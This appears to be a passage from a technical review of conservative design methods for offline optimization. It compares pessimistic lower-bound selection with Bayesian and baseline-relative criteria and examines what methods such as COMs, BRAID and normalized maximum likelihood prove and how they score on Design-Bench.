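Whatever the two designs have in common cancels in φ(x) − φ(r). In the alloy example with 100 measurements, the standard error is 0.32 for the strength at 560 °C and 0.14 at 520 °C, but only 0.20 for the difference. For the two product changes, the estimated effect must exceed 1.09 to certify "both" over "first only" by comparing separate intervals, but only 0.57 using the direct interval for the gain.

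If the quality of r is known exactly, as in the Lipschitz example, nothing cancels, and the criterion ranks designs exactly as pessimism does.

The proof of the pessimistic theorem still works when gains replace qualities. If each estimated gain over r is within b(x, r) of the true gain, the chosen design falls short of any comparator x by at most 2b(x, r). With independent intervals, b(x, r) is b(x) + b(r), so a poorly measured reference weakens the guarantee against every other design, though it does not endanger safety.

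Petrik and colleagues also show that choosing randomly between options can give a positive certified gain when no single option does. Suppose there are two possible states of the world. One candidate beats the reference by 1 in the first state and equals it in the second, and another candidate does the reverse. Each has a certified gain of zero, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a certified average gain of 0.5. A laboratory that can make and test both is certain to find a design that beats the reference by 1.

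### Methods that fall back on a baseline

For problems with many steps, finding the policy with the highest worst-case gain is NP-hard, so later methods approximate it or use simpler rules. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method that keeps the existing policy's probability for any action with fewer recorded uses than a threshold and gives the remaining probability to the action with the best estimate among the others. For example, if a process makes designs A, B and C in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases and C has few measurements, the new process still makes C 20% of the time and makes whichever of A and B has the better estimate the other 80%.

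With high probability, the resulting policy is worse than the old one by at most an error term minus the estimated improvement. The error term shrinks like one over the square root of the threshold, so a high threshold makes the policy safer but leaves fewer actions to improve.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their experiments on 100,000 random datasets, and their method did better than existing ones on both the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Two of the rival methods relied on a separate safety test before replacing the baseline, and that test failed every time. However, copying the baseline has a serious drawback for a designer with a single reference design. Untested designs keep their baseline probability of zero, so the method can only return the reference or a design that has already been measured.

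Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for the function that makes a new policy look worst relative to the behaviour policy. In the one-step case, for each distribution q over designs, the method finds the h that minimizes

h(q) − h(μ) + β × (error of h on the data).

Here μ is the distribution of the recorded designs, and h(q) and h(μ) are the averages of h under q and μ. The method picks the q with the highest worst-case difference h(q) − h(μ). A small β allows functions that fit the data badly, which makes the method more pessimistic.

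Cheng and colleagues prove that, for every β, the choice is at least as good as μ on average, provided that there is enough data to ignore sampling error and f is in the function class. The minimum can never be above the true gain, because f itself has no error on the data. At q = μ the difference is zero for every h, so the minimum for the chosen q is at least zero, and so is its true gain. The guarantee holds even when β is zero and the method ignores the measured qualities. Ordinary pessimism beats the behaviour policy only for well-chosen settings, and an offline designer cannot test which settings work. In one of their control tasks, the method beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

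A guarantee of doing at least as well as the average of the recorded data is weak for design, because the designer can already pick the best measured design. *ARMOR* (2022) allows any reference policy. It keeps every model whose fit to the data is within a tolerance of the best fit, and maximizes the worst-case gain over the reference across those models. It mainly assumes that the true model is in the model class. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops this into a practical method using neural networks and reports results competitive with leading methods. It also notes in its conclusion that if the search for the worst model stops too early, the estimated gain is too high and the safety guarantee fails. With neural networks, it is hard to check that the search has found the worst model.

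### The Bayesian objection

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that maximizing a lower bound is the wrong way to achieve low regret. They assume a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true qualities before any measurements, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. They aim to minimize the level that regret will stay below with a stated posterior probability.

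The following example has the same form as theirs. One option has a known quality of 0. Ten others have independent normal posteriors with mean 1.9 and standard deviation 1. With a multiplier of 2, each of the ten has a lower bound of −0.1, so the pessimistic rule picks the known option, although each of the others has a 97% chance of being better. The known option's average regret is about 3.4, compared with 1.5 for any one of the others. The 90th percentile of regret is 4.2 for the known option and 3.0 for any one of the others. An option with little uncertainty has little chance of being much better than expected, which counts against it when options are judged by regret.

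In simulations with normal priors, Petrik and colleagues found no multiplier for which the LCB rule did better than picking the highest posterior mean. Their algorithm, which spreads the choice over several options to limit regret, did better than both.

Whether a lower bound is the right objective depends on the designer's goal. Minimizing average regret means picking the design with the highest posterior mean m(x), because the average quality of the best option is the same whatever the designer picks. But if the designer wants the highest quality that the chosen design will reach with 95% probability, and the posterior is normal with standard deviation σ(x), the right score is the lower confidence bound m(x) − 1.64σ(x). The multiplier stays at 1.64 however many candidates there are, because the posterior already takes into account the data that led to the choice. Simultaneous intervals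 for a million candidates, by comparison, need a multiplier of 5.5.

A correct prior also removes the optimizer's curse, since the posterior mean of every design, including the chosen one, is its average true quality given the data. In the 1,000-arm example, the greedy rule almost always picked a bad arm because of one lucky pull. Under a uniform prior on payoff rates from 0 to 1, an arm with one successful pull has a posterior mean of 2/3, while the good arm has one of about 0.99. Choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean therefore finds the good arm without any penalty for uncertainty.

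Choosing the design with the highest posterior mean requires a prior the designer can trust, because the posterior mean stays close to the prior mean for designs with few measurements. Suppose the best measured protein has a quality of 0.5, and a prior that treats sequences as unrelated gives each untested one a mean of 0.6, when their actual average is 0.1. A Bayesian designer would pick an untested sequence, which would be worse than the measured protein by 0.4 on average, and could not have detected the error from the dataset. A pessimistic designer would have kept the measured protein because the untested sequences have wide intervals.

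This reply is less convincing when the error widths come from the same prior. A designer who calculates σ(x) from a Gaussian process and treats f as a random draw from it already trusts that process, and under it, choosing the design with the highest m(x) minimizes average regret. The case for pessimism is stronger when the widths depend on weaker assumptions, for example when they come from repeated measurements of each design or a known limit on how fast quality can change.

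### Matching the criterion to the decision

For one irreversible choice, the right rule depends on the consequences of failure. If a part must reach a minimum strength, it is natural to choose the design with the best worst-case value, because it has the highest guaranteed strength. If only average quality matters and the designer trusts the prior, the design with the highest posterior mean is better. A designer who has no trusted prior and wants to limit regret will usually still make the pessimistic choice when there are many untested candidates.

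Gain over a reference is a suitable criterion when a new design would replace a working one. Laroche and colleagues give the examples of software on many separate devices, which engineers cannot quickly patch, and of crop management and clinical tests, where a decision's results may take years to appear. A bad replacement would do harm throughout that time, while keeping the old design would only forgo an improvement. If long use has shown the old design's quality almost exactly, pessimism gives nearly the same ranking as gain over a reference, and the designer only has to check that the winner's lower bound exceeds that quality.

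Choosing a batch of candidates to test is different from choosing a single design, because the laboratory can discard the failures. Suppose two kinds of candidates have independent, normally distributed qualities, the first with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, and the second with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. For a single choice, the first kind is better on both the mean and the lower bound. But if the laboratory tests 128 candidates of one kind and keeps the best, it can expect a quality of about 0.63 from the first kind and 0.82 from the second. The second kind's advantage shrinks if the candidates tend to fail together, for instance because the same surrogate error inflated all their predicted qualities. Design-Bench scores record the best of 128 proposals, so they reward a different kind of choice from the one the pessimistic theorem covers.

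## Conservative design methods: what they prove and how they perform

Most surrogates in design are neural networks, and nobody has a general way to compute valid error widths for them. Practical methods therefore use other ways to stop an optimizer from exploiting high predictions far from the data. Several have theorems, but most of these guarantee something weaker than f(p) ≥ f(x) − 2b(x).

### Conservative Objective Models

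Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build caution into the surrogate's training. Their method, COMs, repeatedly takes a design from the dataset, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and lowers the prediction at the design it reaches. It also raises the predictions on the dataset, so that the surrogate does not simply sink everywhere. The training loss is

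½ × (average of (m(x) − y)² over the data) + α × (average of m over designs found by ascent − average of m over the data).

After training, the method starts from the best measured design and takes 50 steps of ascent on the finished surrogate.

The effect of the loss is easiest to see when the surrogate is a lookup table with a separate prediction for each design. Let p(x) be the share of the dataset that consists of design x, and μ(x) the share of ascents that end at x. For fixed μ, the loss is smallest at

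m(x) = (average measurement of x) − α(μ(x)/p(x) − 1).

Like some of the coverage coefficients, the penalty depends on a density ratio, but it is not a valid error width. For a fixed α it does not shrink as measurements accumulate, and it is negative for any design that appears more often in the data than at the end of an ascent. Suppose α is 0.5, design A makes up 90% of the data and B the other 10%, and half of the ascents end at each. The prediction for A is then 0.22 above its average measurement, and the prediction for B is 2 below its average. A design missing from the data would get a prediction of minus infinity. In a neural network the prediction stays finite and depends on how the network generalizes.

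Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction over the designs found by ascent is no higher than their average true quality. The proof assumes that f and the surrogate change at limited rates and the network is wide enough to behave like a kernel method. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the surrogate never overestimates designs near the data. In the example above, the predictions are 0.89 too low on average over the ascents, as the theorem requires, but the prediction for A is still too high.

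The required size of α depends on how much an ordinary surrogate would overestimate, which an offline designer does not know. The method therefore adjusts α during training so that the average prediction for designs found by ascent exceeds the average for the data by at most τ. On continuous tasks, τ is half a standard deviation of the measured values. If these designs are actually much worse than the data, their predictions can meet this limit and still be far too high.

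The COMs theorem also does not bound how much the surrogate underestimates good designs. The regret bound in the pessimistic theorem depends on such a limit at the comparator, so COMs has no regret bound, even against a design with thousands of measurements.

### Making unfamiliar designs look average

Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, measure uncertainty by refitting the model. They divide the range of measured values into K bins. For each bin, they refit the model on the dataset plus a candidate x labeled with that bin's value, and record the probability the refitted model gives to that value. Dividing the K probabilities by their sum gives a distribution for the quality of x.

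Near the data, the distribution gives high probability only to values similar to those of neighbouring designs. Far away, a flexible network can fit any value added to the data, so the distribution is almost flat and its mean is close to the middle of the measured range. The optimizer maximizes this mean, so it is unlikely to pick a design far from the data. But the mean is not a lower bound, because a terrible design far from the data would still get a middling score.

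Fu and Levine prove that, for qualities between 0 and 1, the mean is within 2√(Γ(x)/2) of the prediction from a model refitted with the candidate's true value. Γ(x) is the logarithm of the sum of the K probabilities before rescaling. The bound resembles an error width, but it limits the distance to the refitted model's prediction, not to f itself. It is informative only when Γ(x) is below 0.5, and with 20 bins Γ(x) can reach 3. The method does not subtract the bound from the mean. It also replaces the full refits with a few gradient steps on K networks, an approximation the theorem does not cover.

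Qi, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, reach a similar result with a different method. The early layers of their network convert a design into a list of numbers, its representation, and the later layers turn that into a prediction. Training pushes the representations of optimized designs to have the same distribution as those of measured designs. If the optimizer moves far from the data, the representation loses the information that separates good designs from bad, and the predictions move towards the dataset's average.

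The theorem gives a lower bound on the average true quality of the optimized designs. The bound is the dataset's average quality plus the predicted gain over that average, minus a term for any remaining difference between the two sets of representations, and minus statistical and modelling errors. A designer can usually beat the dataset's average just by choosing the best measured design.

The lower bound may not exceed that average. Suppose the difference between the representations is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. The predicted gain is then at most the model's maximum rate of change times this distance, and the theorem generally subtracts at least that much. The earlier Lipschitz argument, which ruled out certified gains under a limit on how fast quality changes, has the same form.

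### A lower bound inside a generative model

BRAID, the method that Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, is much closer to the pessimistic rule. It starts from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design over many small steps and has already learned from a large collection of valid designs, such as natural DNA sequences. BRAID fits a surrogate and an error width to the measured designs, then adjusts the diffusion model to maximize

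(average of m(x) − b(x) over generated designs) − α × KL(q, p₀).

Here q is the distribution of generated designs and p₀ is the original model's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree and infinite if q produces designs that p₀ never would. The error-width penalty discourages designs whose quality is uncertain, while the KL penalty discourages invalid ones, such as a protein that could not fold.

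Uehara and colleagues prove that the exact solution is

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp((m(x) − b(x))/α).

In the sequence experiments, α is 0.001. If p₀ gives two designs the same probability and one's lower bound is 0.01 higher, the adjusted model should generate that one about 22,000 times as often. Sampling from the model is therefore close to choosing the valid design with the highest lower bound.

The regret theorem assumes that the error widths are valid at every design that p₀ can produce. Then, for any comparator distribution c that the data cover, the average true quality of the generated designs falls short of the comparator's by at most

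α × KL(c, p₀) + 2√(C(c) × average of b(x)² over the data distribution),

where C(c) is the largest density ratio between c and the data. The proof is the three-line argument for the pessimistic choice, with the divergence added to the score. The first term is the cost of staying close to the original model. For example, if p₀ gave every RNA sequence of 50 letters the same probability, the divergence for a single sequence would be 69, and the term would be 0.07.

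A second version of the theorem measures coverage by features, so untested designs can be comparators. Uehara and colleagues conclude that BRAID can outperform the best design in the data. The theorem allows this but guarantees it only if some comparator beats the best measured design by more than the bound.

Nobody has shown that the confidence widths used in the experiments are valid. One version of BRAID takes the lowest prediction from several networks trained on resampled data. The other calculates a width from the network's last hidden layer and scales it by a fixed multiplier. For 100,000 measurements and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a multiplier more than 100 times an unspecified constant, but the sequence experiments used a multiplier of 0.1.

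The researchers chose 0.1 from three candidates by scoring generated designs with the test function, and they allowed each method up to 2,400 such evaluations for tuning. A designer with an offline problem could not run that many tests.

The sequence experiments used about 700,000 enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity) and about 300,000 RNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes. The researchers trained a scoring network on part of each dataset and removed the best 5% of the enhancers and the best 40% of the RNA sequences from the rest. Both versions of BRAID scored higher than the same procedure without error widths, which supports the use of pessimism.

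But the procedure without error widths also beat two methods that generate designs resembling the top 5% of the data. Much of the improvement therefore came from optimizing the surrogate's predictions, not from subtracting error widths. The scores are predictions from a network trained on similar data, so the surrogate and that network may share some errors, as in the case Bastani and colleagues describe.

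### How Design-Bench scores designs

Researchers usually compare these methods on Design-Bench, which scales scores so that the worst design in a full hidden dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. A design that beats everything in that dataset scores above 1. For most tasks, the methods receive only the poorer designs: the worst half of the eight-letter DNA sequences, the worst 80% of the superconductors and the worst 40% of the robot bodies. For the Hopper task, where each design is the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, they receive the full dataset.

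Beating the best visible design thus partly means recovering what the benchmark withheld, and it does not test the pessimistic guarantee. A method can beat that design with badly wrong error widths if its surrogate happens to extrapolate well. A method with valid widths may also correctly return a design that was already measured, and so show no gain.

The table compares COMs with plain gradient ascent, using scores from 2021 and 2022. Each method proposed 128 designs per run, and the scores are averages over eight runs.

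| Task | Best visible design | COMs, best of 128 | COMs, median | Gradient ascent, best of 128 | Gradient ascent, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.944 | 0.519 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 2.056 | 0.375 | 1.035 | 0.092 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.945 | 0.497 | 0.977 | 0.609 |

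COMs did much better on the three robot tasks, where plain ascent often produced designs far worse than those in the data. On the other two tasks, plain ascent did better on both measures. This fits the theory, in which pessimism prevents losses from false predictions but gives up gains when uncertain predictions are right.

Over the seven tasks in the original COMs paper, the average best-of-128 score was 0.985 for COMs and 0.852 for the next best method. Most of this lead comes from the Hopper task, without which COMs averages 0.81 and its closest rival 0.80. On a GFP task, eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, so the task was little use for comparing them. The 2022 version of the benchmark leaves it out.

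Trabucco and colleagues also tested something closer to a lower confidence bound in *Design-Bench*. They trained five networks and ran gradient ascent on either the lowest of the five predictions or their mean. The median scores of the two versions differed by less than 0.03 on every task, although using the lowest prediction should help if the spread between networks is a good guide to error. A difference this small is to be expected if the networks mostly make the same mistakes.

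### One choice and the best of 128

Trabucco and colleagues say they score batches because producing a single optimal design from offline data is very difficult. The median column in the table is closer to the single choice that the pessimistic theorem covers, because it shows how well a typical proposal performs. For COMs, the median is clearly above the best visible design only on the DNA task. On Hopper it is far below, although the best of 128 proposals is twice as good as anything in the data. A designer would do better than the median if the surrogate ranked the proposals well, but the best-of-128 score doesn't measure how well it ranks them.

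Fu and Levine's superconductor results have the same pattern. The benchmark's scoring model predicted a critical temperature of 127 kelvin for the best of their 128 designs and 66 for the median design. The best material already in the dataset had a critical temperature of 74 kelvin, so a design picked at random from the 128 would usually have been worse.

A batch's best score can even rise while the method is failing. Uehara and colleagues also adjusted an image generator to produce attractive pictures of a requested subject, scoring any picture without the subject as zero. The original model's 400 pictures averaged 5.8, with a highest score of 7.0. After long training without error widths, 389 of 400 pictures no longer showed the subject and the average fell to 0.2, but the highest score rose to 7.6.

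### Results from 2025 and 2026

COMs remains a standard baseline. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) includes it among 12 comparison methods on four Design-Bench tasks. On both robot-body tasks and the DNA task, the COMs scores above are within 0.05 of the highest score among the seven recent methods that Lyu and colleagues tested in 2026. On Superconductor, the COMs score is just below the lowest of the seven. The comparison is rough because implementations differ, but it does not suggest a large advance on these tasks in five years.

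Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks in 2026, and their own method, UGTL, had the best average rank, 3.1. A method that learns to rank designs came second with 4.8. UGTL uses a surrogate's gradient and an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty to arrange measured designs into sequences of increasing quality, and trains a diffusion model to generate such sequences. It then groups the candidates into clusters and picks a varied batch.

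UGTL beat the best visible design on all five tasks, but it does not choose designs by a lower bound. Qian and colleagues motivate the method with guarantees they prove for accurate surrogates, but those guarantees do not establish that its surrogate is accurate enough on any of the five tasks. Picking a varied batch also raises the chance that at least one candidate is very good, which improves a best-of-batch score but does not help a designer who can make only one.

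### Avoiding failures and finding gains

Experimental results agree best with the theory on avoiding failures. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true quality of designs during gradient ascent. With an ordinary surrogate, quality could reach a good level but soon fell, so the result depended on stopping at the right step. With COMs, quality stayed high for much longer. This stability is valuable even without a valid bound, because an offline designer cannot see the true quality and so does not know when to stop.

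Qi and colleagues took a different cautious approach, matching representations, and scored better overall than COMs on four continuous Design-Bench tasks. Adding a COMs-style penalty brought no further improvement. They chose the matching strength using true scores, as earlier work had done, but also proposed a rule that needs no new tests. The rule considers only settings that make the representations nearly match and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out data. It did about as well as tuning on true scores, while offline tuning rules for COMs and gradient ascent did much worse.

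The theorems do not explain the gains over the best visible design. Plain gradient ascent has no protection against overestimates, yet it found DNA sequences and superconductors that scored well above the best visible ones, and even its median proposals beat them. The surrogate must have learned a pattern that held beyond the data. Additive or local structure in the objective could produce such a pattern, but there is no proof for any of these methods that the network has found one. On the Ant task, the same kind of surrogate led to designs much worse than the best visible one, and a designer could not have predicted from the dataset alone whether to expect a gain or a loss.

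### Counting how often the bounds hold

The most direct test of a pessimistic method would compare the lower bound it gives its chosen design with that design's true quality, and count how often the bound holds over many datasets. The main results for COMs, normalized maximum likelihood, matched representations and BRAID do not include this count. Choi reports it for conformal bounds on an optimizer's proposals, but only on one synthetic problem. The benchmarks of Lawal and colleagues and of Greenman and colleagues count how often intervals contain the true value, but on test points that no optimizer selected.

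Researchers could run this test with existing data. Design-Bench has a measured value for every eight-letter DNA sequence, so they could check a method's lower bound at all of them, including the one it ranks highest. They could also measure how far the top-ranked sequence falls short of each well-covered sequence and compare the shortfall with twice the error width. The check for COMs is even simpler because its theorem concerns the average prediction over designs found by gradient ascent. The benchmark already scores 128 such designs in every run, so researchers would only need to add the surrogate's average prediction for them.
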